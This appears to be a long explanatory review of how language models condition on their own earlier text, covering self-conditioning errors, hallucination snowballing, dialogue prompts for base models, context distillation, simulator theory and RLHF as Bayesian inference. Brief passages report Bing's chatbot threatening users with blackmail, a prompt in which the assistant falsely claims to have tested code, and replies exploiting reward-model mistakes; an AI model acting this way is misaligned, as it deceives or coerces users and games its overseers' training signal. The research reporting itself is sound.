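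The decline might come from the growing length of the prefix or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, controlled the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

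Larger models kept the total correct for more turns and handled length better, but planted errors reduced their accuracy more. The same was true of much larger frontier models that answered without reasoning. Like the growing gap in Codex, this pattern fits the mixture account but is weak evidence for it, because larger models start from a higher accuracy and so can fall further.

The planted histories are good evidence that errors cause further errors, because length and format stay the same. They are weaker evidence that the model infers a careless writer, because wrong totals also obscure the rule, since the totals no longer change by the numbers in the list. One could separate these explanations by planting errors in one kind of task and testing the model on another in the same conversation. Sinha and colleagues leave tasks with varied steps to future work.

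### What reasoning changed

Qwen3 models can also write out their reasoning before each answer. When they did, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever the error rate in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models do much more in one turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3, which has 670 billion parameters, could not reliably add even two numbers in a turn. Its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, could add over 100, and GPT-5 could add over 2,100.

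Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons for the immunity to earlier errors. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to get answers right rather than to produce the most likely continuation of the text. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may make each turn more independent. Writing out the steps was not enough on its own, since Gemma3 models prompted to reason, with their earlier reasoning left in the history, still did worse after errors. These models differed from the Qwen3 models in both respects, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters.

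When earlier turns contained only answers, the Gemma3 models stopped reasoning altogether, even when explicitly told to think step by step. A long run of bare answers was apparently stronger evidence about the next reply than one sentence of instruction.

Deleting old turns helped too. Gemma3 12B kept an accurate total for longer when it saw fewer of its recent turns, although this shortens the prefix as well as removing errors. Deletion works here because only the last total matters. Ordinary conversations may often tolerate such cuts too, since *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* finds that reply quality often holds up with as little as a tenth of the context. Asking a model to recheck its previous total helped less. Gemma3 improved at first, then ran out of space, while the Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors during the check.

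Sinha and colleagues looked for the effect in realistic work by reading annotated failures of agents, models that carry out tasks by taking actions. They judged that something similar occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a shopping test, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. These estimates are loose, since an agent may also repeat a failed approach because it has no better one.

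### An answer first and a justification afterwards

A wrong answer can also lead to a specific further error. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions about whether a number was prime, whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connected two cities. Both models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time. GPT-4 averaged 16.6% correct and ChatGPT 39.9%, but every question in a set had the same correct answer, so a bias towards the other answer could by itself produce scores this low.

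GPT-4 denied that 9677 is prime and justified this by claiming that 13 × 745 = 9677, although the product is 9685. In a separate session, it correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677. When asked separately about their own false claims, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%. In the prime-number set, the correct answer to all these follow-up questions was "no", so a model that simply tended to say no would also have appeared to recognize its errors. Even so, a false claim in a justification is poor evidence that the model lacks the relevant fact.

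Zhang and colleagues then added "Let's think step by step" to the questions. The error rate fell to zero on the senator questions, at most 10% on primes and at most 30% on flights. In about 95% of the cases where GPT-4 still answered wrongly, its reasoning contained a claim that it would reject if asked separately. Reasoning before answering prevented most of the early commitments, but a mistake within the reasoning could have the same effect.

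### Observing an action and choosing one

A person who writes "No, 9677 is not prime" has usually found a factor or looked the number up, so a reader can reasonably expect a factor to follow. When a model samples "No" without doing either, the word doesn't carry that information. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) analyzes the general problem.

In the simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert learns that each box gets opened half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model chooses a box itself, it may pick box 1 at random. It then treats that choice as if the expert had made it and assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1, although the true probability is still one half.

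Write θ for the hidden fact, a for the action and o for what happens next. After watching an expert, the right calculation is

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

After choosing the action without knowing θ, it is

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) marks an intervention, an action that someone sets without regard to the hidden fact θ. The factor P(a | θ) disappears because the choice of action is no longer evidence about θ, although the result of the action still is.

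A model that treats its own actions as an expert's can become more confident in a choice that has just failed. Ortega and colleagues describe a slot machine with five arms, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. Their noisy expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10%. Suppose the model picks arm 3 and wins nothing. If it treats the pick as the expert's, its probability that arm 3 is best rises from 0.20 to 0.33. If it treats the pick as an intervention, the probability falls to 0.08. In three published runs of 20 pulls that used the first method, two settled on a wrong arm, while all three runs that used the second ended up mostly picking the best arm.

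Treating the model's own steps as interventions would keep the weights on the careful and careless writers at 0.9 and 0.1, so the expected error rate would stay at 4.8% however many errors the model made. If a person made the errors, the expected rate should still rise to 19.5% after the first and 28.9% after the second. The right prediction therefore depends on who wrote the prefix, which is often impossible to tell from plain text.

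Ortega and colleagues propose training that keeps the model's own action in the history but scores its prediction against what an expert would have done at that point. This requires an expert who can respond to the model's choices. Recordings, including pre-training text, don't contain those responses and often omit what the expert knew.

### Stories and questions of fact

It is still correct for a model to condition on its own words in a story. Sampling one token at a time draws whole texts from the model's distribution only if each draw takes the earlier tokens into account. If the model treated its words as interventions, its stories would become incoherent. After "She heard the lock turn and screamed", the weight of fiction would stay at 0.78 instead of rising to 0.99, and each new sentence would still have a one in ten chance of coming from a news report.

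Ortega and colleagues open with an imagined chatbot at a fast-food restaurant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a customer's correction that the restaurant serves tacos, then says cheeseburgers again. If this were a play, the chatbot's line would determine what is on the menu, but in a real restaurant the line is only a guess about what the kitchen serves. Conditioning on that guess misleads the model when it treats the guess as a statement from someone who has seen the menu.

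Suppose people who say whether a number is prime are right 95% of the time, while a model that answers at once can only guess. After sampling "not prime", the model continues as if that answer had a 95% chance of being true, although the chance is 50%. Unlike the location of the prize, whether 9677 is prime can be calculated from the question alone, so giving the model time to calculate can fix this problem. This fits the improvement that Zhang and colleagues got from having models reason before answering. Ortega and colleagues likewise note that the difference between observing and intervening becomes small when the prefix already gives good evidence of the hidden fact.

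A language model conditions on the text it has already written, which helps keep a long story consistent but can also make it drift. The Astral Codex Ten post *Janus' GPT Wrangling* relays reports from janus, the pseudonymous researcher behind the "Simulators" theory. In one example, GPT-3 writes a Victorian story in which a character takes out a cell phone. The characters may then start discussing the inconsistencies in their world and whether they are in a dream or a simulation. These reports are anecdotes without counts, and janus often used a tool for choosing among alternative continuations. Still, the mixture formula makes such a turn plausible. If dream and simulation stories had a weight of 1% before the phone appeared, and a phone is 1,000 times as likely in them as in ordinary Victorian fiction, their weight would rise to 91%.

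In another of the reports, GPT-3 gets stuck repeating itself, then drifts into saying that the text came from a language model, which happens to be correct. The post attributes this to GPT-3's training text, where many of the endless loops were samples of GPT-2's output in discussions of that model.

### Repeating, carrying over and trusting an earlier error

Several newer studies examine other ways an earlier error can lead to further errors. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, identifies copying as the main one. Gumaan tested six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on failed calls to software tools. When the models chose among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 once the history contained the call and its error message. Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement and found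 that the text of the call itself accounted for 83% of the effect.

Copying explains repeated mistakes without assuming that the model infers a careless writer. It explains less of the running-total result, where every turn calls for a new number. The copying explanation also leads to different remedies. Replacing the failed call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. Deleting the attempt and trying again, which restored the prefix that had produced the failure, made exact repeats 2.6 times as common.

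An error can also persist without making new errors more likely. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) used Qwen3-8B without reasoning to number each record in a long ledger. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval added 10 to one number in the model's history, it kept counting from the wrong value in all 20 runs. Repeating the true count before each message corrected all 20, usually within one step. Sinha and colleagues' scoring rule would count every step after the planted error as correct, so this is not self-conditioning.

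In the same ledger task, errors in recognising repeated records became more frequent late in the run, partly because the late steps involved records from much further back. A rising error rate alone therefore doesn't establish self-conditioning, and the planted histories of Sinha and colleagues remain the better test.

Correcting the history can make results worse if the error has already changed something outside the text. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents after they had saved a wrong value, then let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. The new model got 66% of the remaining targets right after a note that identified the mistake and gave the right value, compared with 51% after a neutral note. Rewriting the history so that the agent appeared to have saved the right value lowered the share from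 50% to 44%. If the new model had simply copied from the history, the share should have risen, because the history now contained the right value. The model may instead have trusted the false record and left the wrong value in place, though the two edits also differed in other ways.

A second experiment varied whether a database change had happened. When the change was in place, task success was 49% after a message reporting success and 38% after one reporting failure. When the change wasn't in place, task success was 28% after a message reporting success and 45% after one reporting failure. Relying on the history is thus useful when the history is true, and a model that ignored everything it had written would lose that benefit.

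Recent models still do worse after their own wrong answers. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with mistakes already in the conversation, either as the assistant's earlier replies or as a user's suggestion. Performance fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. Gemini could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, so some reasoning before the answer may not be enough to prevent the drop. The task differs from the running-total task because the user asks the same question again and the model can repeat its previous answer.

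Nam and colleagues then trained smaller models by reinforcement learning on conversations with planted errors, rewarding correct answers. When the context contained mistakes, these models did 43 to 60% better than models given the same kind of training without planted errors. The method resembles the training Ortega and colleagues proposed, except that an automatic check of the answer replaces the expert.

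## Turning a base model into an assistant with a dialogue prompt

Bugs and wrong totals in a prefix can make a model's continuation worse, so a prefix designed to improve the continuation should be able to do so. The best-known example is the dialogue prompt, which presents the text as a transcript of someone asking questions and a knowledgeable assistant answering them. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic used one to make a base model act as a passable assistant without further training.

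### A question without a frame

A base model won't necessarily answer a question. *Generation by Prompting*, a set of lecture notes from Calvin University, gives the example of "The capital of France is", which could come from a quiz worksheet, the answer key to that quiz, a travel blog or an encyclopedia. If all four are equally likely at first, adding a colon might leave only the worksheet and the answer key, at 50% each. A worksheet goes on to the next question, so the model would write "Paris" only about half the time, even if it completed every answer key correctly. Given the full question, "What is the capital of France?", the model might list four answer options or ask for the capitals of England, Belgium and Italy.

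Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, report similar behaviors. Base models repeat the question, add more questions, supply background, or answer incoherently or unhelpfully. Newer base models still do this. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) compares two versions of Ministral 3, a 3-billion-parameter model. The base version continued the text of an instruction, while the post-trained version answered it.

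A frame is text around a request that indicates what kind of document the request belongs to. In the usual dialogue prompt, as Shanahan and colleagues describe it, a preamble sets the scene like the opening of a play, and some sample dialogue follows, with the speaker's name before each line. Software then inserts the user's words, has the model continue as the assistant, and hides the names. If s stands for the possible speakers, the mixture formula becomes

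p(reply | frame, question) = Σ_s p(s | frame, question) · p(reply | question, s, frame)

Here is an example with made-up numbers. The third column gives how likely each speaker makes the frame, relative to the quiz writer.

| Who writes next | Weight after the question alone | Relative likelihood of frame | Weight with frame | Chance of a correct, direct reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz writer | 0.50 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
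| Casual forum user | 0.30 | 5 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Knowledgeable speaker | 0.20 | 200 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The frame raises the overall chance of a correct, direct reply from 28% to 87%. It can also help a given speaker answer, for example by supplying a fact the answer needs, which is why the last factor of the formula also includes the frame.

### Fourteen conversations

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) prompted models of up to 52 billion parameters with 14 fictional conversations totalling 4,600 words. Two of the researchers wrote the prompt quickly, before they had any tests to tailor it to. The assistant in the conversations is always polite, helpful and accurate, but it never has to refuse a harmful request.

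Crowd workers then asked the models for help with any text-based task they liked. At each turn they saw replies from two models and chose the more helpful and honest one. The table gives some of the results from about 6,000 comparisons.

| First model | Second model | Share preferring the first |
|---|---|---|
| 200M parameters | 52B | 16% |
| 800M | 52B | 25% |
| 3B | 52B | 34% |
| 13B | 52B | 45% |
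| 13B, one conversation in the prompt | 13B | 44% |
| 52B, one conversation in the prompt | 52B | 47% |
| 13B, prompt trained in | 13B | 46% |
| 52B, prompt trained in | 52B | 46% |

Every model had the full prompt unless the table lists an exception, so the first four rows measure the effect of size. Askell and colleagues left out models with no prompt because such models would rarely have kept to the dialogue format. We therefore can't tell from these comparisons how much the prompt helped compared with having no prompt.

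The comparisons do show that one conversation worked nearly as well as fourteen. The mixture formula predicts this if the first conversation already gives the helpful speaker most of the weight. But the raters may also have missed real differences. They barely preferred the 52-billion-parameter model to the 13-billion-parameter one, and Askell and colleagues attribute this to the raters, who had only simple instructions and a reason to finish quickly. If the comparisons were spread evenly over the 14 pairs of models, each share would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the 47% is not clearly different from an even split.

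The researchers also wrote about 200 test items, each with a better and a worse reply, on helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and other matters. With the prompt, models picked the better reply more often, and their accuracy improved more with model size than it did without the prompt. Harmlessness improved too, which is hard to explain as copying because the prompt contains no refusals. It makes more sense if the model infers what kind of speaker it is continuing, since someone who is polite and careful in 14 conversations is unlikely to help build a bomb.

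On coding problems, the prompt lowered the scores of small models but noticeably raised those of the two largest, which had been trained further on Python. It isn't clear that the 14 conversations caused the gain, because the prompted version of the test also put each problem inside a dialogue in which the assistant claims to have tested the function and to know that it is correct. The claim is false, since the model hadn't run anything, but such a claim plausibly precedes working code more often than broken code. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess a passage's last word, the prompt slightly lowered accuracy at every size, and the layout of the passage affected accuracy far more than the prompt did.

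To test toxicity, Askell and colleagues had the models continue 1,000 sentence openings, half of them already toxic, and scored the results with a classifier. Without the prompt, larger models wrote more toxic text. The prompt reduced toxicity, and on toxic openings it did so more for larger models. Here too the test changed along with the prompt. The user in the dialogue asks for a non-toxic ending, so the reduction combines the effect of the dialogue frame with that of a direct request.

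### Training the prompt into the model

The models had to process this long prompt in every conversation, and it filled about four-fifths of the 8,192 tokens they could read at once. Fine-tuning a model on the prompt instead has a different effect from conditioning on it, which Askell and colleagues illustrate with the numbers from 1 to 63.

A model with the numbers 1 to 63 as its prefix gives a very high probability to 64 as the next number. Models fine-tuned on the same list until they could count with very high confidence still didn't give a high probability to 64 as the start of a text. Fine-tuning had raised p(1), p(2 | 1) and so on up to p(63 | 1 … 62), but none of these is the probability that a new text opens with 64. Likewise, fine-tuning a model on 14 conversations raises the probability it gives to those conversations, while putting them in its prefix raises the probability that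 a fifteenth comes next.

Context distillation trains a model to predict without the prompt what it would have predicted with it. Write C for the prompt, p₀ for the original model and p_θ for the model in training. The loss is

L(θ) = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

where X is text from a large corpus. At each position in X, the original model predicts the next token with the prompt above the text, and the new model predicts it without the prompt. Training then reduces the KL divergence between the two predictions. The corpus supplies only the positions at which to compare them, so the new model learns from the prompted predictions and not from the token that actually came next.

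The mixture formula makes clear what this achieves. Suppose that the prompt matters only through the genre weights. Then

p₀(X | C) = Σ_g p(g | C) · p(X | g)

This is the original mixture with p(g | C) in place of the prior p(g). A perfectly distilled model would therefore start with the mixture weights that the original model has only after reading the prompt.

To save storage, Askell and colleagues kept only the 50 highest probabilities at each position. The vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, and all the others went into a 51st category. With p for the stored probabilities and q for those of the model in training, the loss at one position is

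Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ) + p_rest log(p_rest / q_rest)

where k runs from 1 to 50. If the top 50 tokens have a total probability of 0.97, the loss pushes the new model to give the remaining 65,486 a total of 0.03, but it doesn't constrain how the model divides that 0.03 among them. The loss can therefore reach zero without the two distributions being equal, although the difference should rarely matter for typical replies.

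Half of the text in X came from ordinary pre-training data, and half was questions from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, with the assistant's name before each answer. All the stored probabilities came from the 52-billion-parameter model, so smaller models were learning from a larger one as well as from the prompt. Even so, the distilled 13-billion-parameter model lost slightly more often than it won against the same model with the full prompt.

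On the 200 test items, distillation worked better than fine-tuning on the prompt. Putting two short conversations before each item removed most of the difference. Fine-tuning had apparently taught the models how an assistant replies, but not to predict that the next text would come from an assistant.

*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) extends the method to instructions, examples and written reasoning. In one experiment, the teacher was an 11-billion-parameter model that could already follow instructions. The teacher received a description of each task with four examples, and a copy of it learned to give the same answers from the input alone. Over ten tasks, the copy's score for overlap with reference answers rose from 9.0 to 34.7, compared with 43.4 for the teacher. The initial score was low because nothing in the copy's prefix indicated which task to do. On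 a task of translating questions into database queries, distilling eight examples beat ordinary fine-tuning on them by 9%.

A distilled model can rely on the wrong cue. Snell and colleagues trained a model to do one of four tasks according to a number in its prefix, then shuffled the numbers and trained it again. When each number appeared with only one kind of text in this second round, the model scored 68% with the right number and 61% with a wrong one, so it was mostly inferring the task from the text. When every number appeared with every kind of text, it scored 70% and 16%. Castillo and colleagues spliced unrelated segments together for a similar reason.

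### Three examples in place of post-training

Lin and colleagues measured how much post-training adds by comparing base models with their post-trained versions one token at a time. They had Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 questions, always taking the most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and partial reply and checked where it ranked the chat model's token. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Across three pairs of models, they report that 5 to 7% of tokens fell outside the top three, slightly below the 7.8% that these figures imply.

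Many of the tokens outside the top three were stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or belonged to apologies and refusals. The key facts in the answers mostly appeared at positions where the two models agreed. Lin and colleagues conclude that post-training mainly teaches a way of talking, and that knowledge comes from pre-training.

The figures are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the base model always saw a reply that the chat model had begun. After "Thank you for asking! The", an answer is the natural continuation, so the opening words already served as a frame. Consistent with this, the two models differed most at the start of a reply. A few different tokens can also change a reply substantially. In a reply of 200 tokens, 7.8% is about 16 positions, and a single "cannot" may decide whether the user gets an answer.

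A more direct test is to have the base model write the whole reply. Lin and colleagues did this with a 1,011-token prompt they call URIAL. It contains rules and three questions with sample answers. The questions are about renewable energy, how to interrogate a suspect lawfully, and how to torture a friend who stole money. In the last answer, the assistant comforts the user and suggests better options. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded replies from 1 to 5 on six qualities.

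With a bare template for questions and answers, Llama-2-7b averaged 2.90. Ordinary solved examples raised this to 3.18, examples chosen for their similarity to each question to 3.72, and URIAL, which uses three fixed answers in the right style, to 4.33, close to the chat version's 4.47. The fixed answers helped more than answers to similar questions, which suggests that they worked mainly by selecting a speaker. With URIAL, the base versions of Llama-2-70b and Mistral-7b beat their official post-trained versions (4.74 to 4.67 and 4.63 to 4.44). The researchers modelled the style on replies from ChatGPT and GPT-4, which were also the judges, so the scores may favour URIAL. This is less worrying because human annotators agreed with the automatic verdict in 87.8% of paired comparisons.

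The result held up less well on other models. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tried the same prompt on nine base models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* They used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades the answers to a question and a follow-up on a ten-point scale. Four of the pairs are below.

| Model | Base with URIAL, first answer | Post-trained, first answer | Base with URIAL, follow-up | Post-trained, follow-up |
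|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Only the first two base models beat their post-trained versions on the first answer, and Lin and colleagues had already tested both. None did on the follow-up. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this is because each example in the prompt has only one question and one answer. Adding a follow-up to each example raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, but Mistral-7B-v0.2's only from 5.55 to 5.68. *RIDE* (2025) also reports that a base model beat its post-trained version with the help of restyled examples, but the model was again Mistral-7B-v0.1.

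Zhao and colleagues also altered the three examples to see what made them work. The scores below are for the first answer.

| What the prompt contained | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Each answer under the wrong question | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Answers to unrelated kinds of question | 4.13 | 3.73 |
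| Questions with their own answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |

Example questions without answers make the prefix look like a quiz worksheet, and both models did worse with them than with no examples. Answers alone did almost as well as complete examples, presumably because the style of the answers identifies the speaker. Mismatched answers hurt performance, whereas Min and colleagues found that random labels barely mattered in classification. A wrong label is still one of the expected words, but answering a question about a murder suspect with a page of renewable energy sources makes the prefix look like text by someone who ignores questions.

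Adding more examples stopped helping after 10 to 30. In the formula, once the right speaker has nearly all the weight, more examples can help much only if they make that speaker better at answering. The rules at the top of the URIAL prompt made no clear difference, with or without examples, much as a comment asking for correct code had barely affected Codex.

Mistral-7B-v0.2's scores depended heavily on the sampling temperature, while those of the post-trained version hardly changed. With no examples, the base model scored 6.61 when it always took the most likely token, with a penalty for repetition, not far below its 7.00 with URIAL. Choosing the most likely tokens therefore often gave good answers even when random sampling did not, and post-training helped partly by making random samples dependable. Lin and colleagues don't suggest URIAL as a general replacement for post-training, which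 they expect to be necessary for coding, mathematics and multi-step tasks.

Recent base models may also need less of a frame, because recent web text contains chatbot transcripts. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that base models such as Llama and Mistral may have trained on other models' output, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively clean. Suppose that an assistant has a weight of 0.05 after a certain bare question when transcripts make up 0.1% of the corpus. If transcripts grew to 1%, that weight would rise to about 0.34 under the mixture formula. Transcripts in the training data might explain part of Mistral's good score without examples, but so might ordinary question-and-answer pages. Training two models on the same web text, one of them without the transcripts, would measure the effect directly.

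### When the transcript goes wrong

A transcript contains both sides of a conversation, so a base model that has finished the assistant's reply will go on to write the user's next line. Askell and colleagues used this to end the assistant's turn, with software that stopped the model when it generated the label that introduces the human speaker.

The same habit nearly spoiled the toxicity test, because the models, left to continue, often added a line in which the user thanked the assistant. The classifier scored these lines too, and on toxic openings they lowered the average toxicity by more than the prompt itself did. The researchers had to block the user label to measure the assistant alone.

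A long conversation can also outweigh the prompt. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a preamble describes the assistant only briefly, and the dialogue then adds to that description or overrides it. In February 2023, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine threatened users with blackmail and professed love for them. Rejected lovers are common in fiction, so after enough talk of love, a model assigns some probability to replies in the voice of such a character, even if the preamble describes a search assistant.

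Other failures come from a convincing character that misrepresents the model's limits. Askell and colleagues worry about an assistant that seems honest but implies that it can book a flight, because the people it resembles could. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a model that names France as World Cup champions because it was trained before Argentina won in 2022. A helpful, well-informed person would have given the same answer in 2018. A prompt can make the assistant sound candid, but it can't supply facts about the model that the training text doesn't contain.

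### Authors, simulators and roles

The formula for replies includes a speaker, but that alone doesn't mean the network represents one. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that models sometimes infer partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the prefix, and that these representations then influence what the models write.

Andreas illustrates this with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another, and the rest believe everything in both. Each article lists ten statements that its single author believes. Andreas trained a small LSTM on 10,000 articles without author names. 31% of the articles it then wrote fitted the first type of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third, close to the true proportions. A linear classifier identified the author's type from the network's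 state at the fifth token 98% of the time. Starting the network in the average state for the first type made it write as that type in 89% of samples.

The last result is the most useful, because it shows that the state affects the output and doesn't merely correlate with the type of author. It comes from a very simple world, but Andreas describes a similar finding by Radford and colleagues on real text. In a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, a single unit predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, and fixing its value controlled whether the network wrote praise or complaints.

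The evidence for goals comes from prompts. On TruthfulQA, a standard prompt gave about 38% truthful answers. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had thought carefully, and fell below 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained information about the test questions.

Andreas concedes that real models fall well short of this picture. With the Professor Smith prompt, 42% of the answers were still untruthful. In another sample, a version of GPT-3 contradicted itself, writing that the narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died and then that she had always made it for them in childhood. Andreas also notes that a model trained on authors who disagree has no single set of beliefs, although each author it infers does.

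In *Simulators*, janus builds a broader theory on the same distinction by comparing a language model to a law of physics. The law determines how things move, whether they are people or rocks. Similarly, the model is a simulator, and the characters in its text are simulacra. janus's prediction orthogonality thesis holds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill, up to a limit set by the model's own power. A character's goals are therefore poor evidence of any goal in the network, because the same network could continue the opponent's text just as well.

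The simulator theory requires only the text so far, a rule that gives probabilities for the next token, and repeated sampling. The network doesn't have to contain a working model of the scene that it moves forward in time, though the word "simulator" suggests one. Because the theory, read this way, explains little about what happens inside the network, it can't be used to predict which characters a given model will play well. It also assumes that training produced a predictor. The persona selection model applies a similar idea to assistants after post-training, where that assumption is less secure.

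Shanahan and colleagues prefer to describe a dialogue agent as role-playing the character in its prompt. This lets people use words like "believes" about the character without attributing beliefs to the network. They see no authentic voice behind the roles, so a user who tricks a polite assistant into abuse has brought out another character, not the model's real self. They admit that the metaphor is imperfect because a model's part, unlike an actor's, is not settled in advance, as their game of twenty questions illustrates. They add that if the agent can send email, it may matter little whether it is acting for itself or only playing someone who does.

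### Predicting an author and being one

All these accounts describe the model in terms of the characters it produces. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, objects that predicting someone's text is a different task from writing it, and often a harder one. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, as in "8633, 89, 97". The author could pick 89 and 97 and multiply them, but a model that processes the text from left to right has to factor 8633 to predict the rest. Similarly, a scientist reports results by looking at the data, but a model has to predict them from the description of the experiment.

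Training can therefore reward abilities beyond those of the people who wrote the corpus. A model that could factor large numbers would have a lower loss on such pages than the people who wrote them would achieve by guessing. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to predict their mistakes, and who can play that person convincingly without being prone to those mistakes herself.

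If a model plays a careless character well in a test, its errors may reveal little about what it could do as a careful one, as the scores with and without Professor Smith suggest. But a test that relies on a frame can't reveal an ability that no likely character would display. A frame also can't supply an ability the network lacks. If a transcript shows a great mathematician about to factor a 200-digit number and the network can't find the factors, it will write plausible wrong ones in the mathematician's voice.

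Readers of the essay disputed its conclusion that models are predictors and not simulators. Some argued that it proves only that the training task is prediction, which nobody had denied, and leaves open how a trained network predicts. Others objected to the claim that the task is harder than being a human. Perfect prediction is certainly beyond any person, but predicting text well enough to pass for a typical person may be much easier, and real networks fall far short of perfection. Defenders took the essay to claim only that the training loss keeps rewarding improvement past the human level. That narrower claim is sound and compatible with calling the sampled text a simulation, but it doesn't establish how far past the human level any particular network gets.

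## Assistants after further training

A dialogue prompt does not change the network's parameters. The assistants most people use have also been post-trained, which does change the parameters, so the mixture formula may no longer describe these assistants. Is such an assistant still a base model with some continuations made more likely? For one common kind of post-training, this question has a clear mathematical answer under ideal conditions.

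### Reward as evidence

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. The language model then generates replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If training maximized only the average score, the best possible model would give all its probability to the highest-scoring reply, and a user who asked for a story ten times would get the same one each time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and point out that it would happen even if the reward matched human preferences perfectly.

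A widely used remedy is to penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. Write p for the model's distribution over replies to a prompt before this training, π for its distribution afterwards, r(x) for the reward of reply x, and β for the weight of the penalty. Training then tries to maximize

J(π) = Σ π(x) · r(x) − β · KL(π ‖ p)

Writing out the KL divergence and collecting both terms under one sum gives

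J(π) = −β Σ π(x) log [ π(x) / ( p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) ) ]

The products p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) don't generally add up to one, so call their sum Z and define

π*(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Substituting Z · π*(x) for the product turns the objective into

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best possible model.

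Suppose a base model gives two replies with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, their rewards are 0 and 1, and β is 0.25. Multiplying each probability by e^(reward/β) gives 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9 and 0.1 × e⁴ = 5.46. Dividing by the sum of these products raises the rarer reply's probability to 0.86. A third reply with probability zero would stay at zero however high its reward.

The log odds between two replies change by the difference in their rewards divided by β, which is 4 nats here. Bayes' rule changes log odds in the same way, so Korbak and colleagues treat π* as a posterior distribution, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence that a reply is good. One could also draw from π* without training, by sampling from the starting model and keeping every reply with reward 1 but only 1.8% (e⁻⁴) of those with reward 0. In the example, this would take about nine samples for each reply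 kept.

If the reward depended only on genre, training would change the genre weights but not the distribution of text within each genre, as a perfectly chosen prompt would. Real rewards are also higher for better replies within a genre. In the earlier example of the student's question, no choice of genre could raise the chance of a correct proof above one half. By the formula, training with a reward of 1 for a correct proof, 0 for a wrong one and β at 0.25 raises that chance from 50% to 98%.

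### Where training departs from the formula

The formula describes the best possible result, and actual training may not reach it. A reply that the model gives once in a billion samples will almost never come up in training and so will almost never be rewarded, although the formula counts it like any other. This matters for whether reinforcement learning can add abilities. Developers may also stop training early instead of using an explicit penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that the two often have similar effects in practice, but that the proof probably doesn't cover early stopping.

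The reward is also only an estimate of what people want. In two projects that Korbak and colleagues cite, researchers agreed with the paid annotators' preferences 77% and 63% of the time. Training conditions the model on getting a high score, which a reply can get by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

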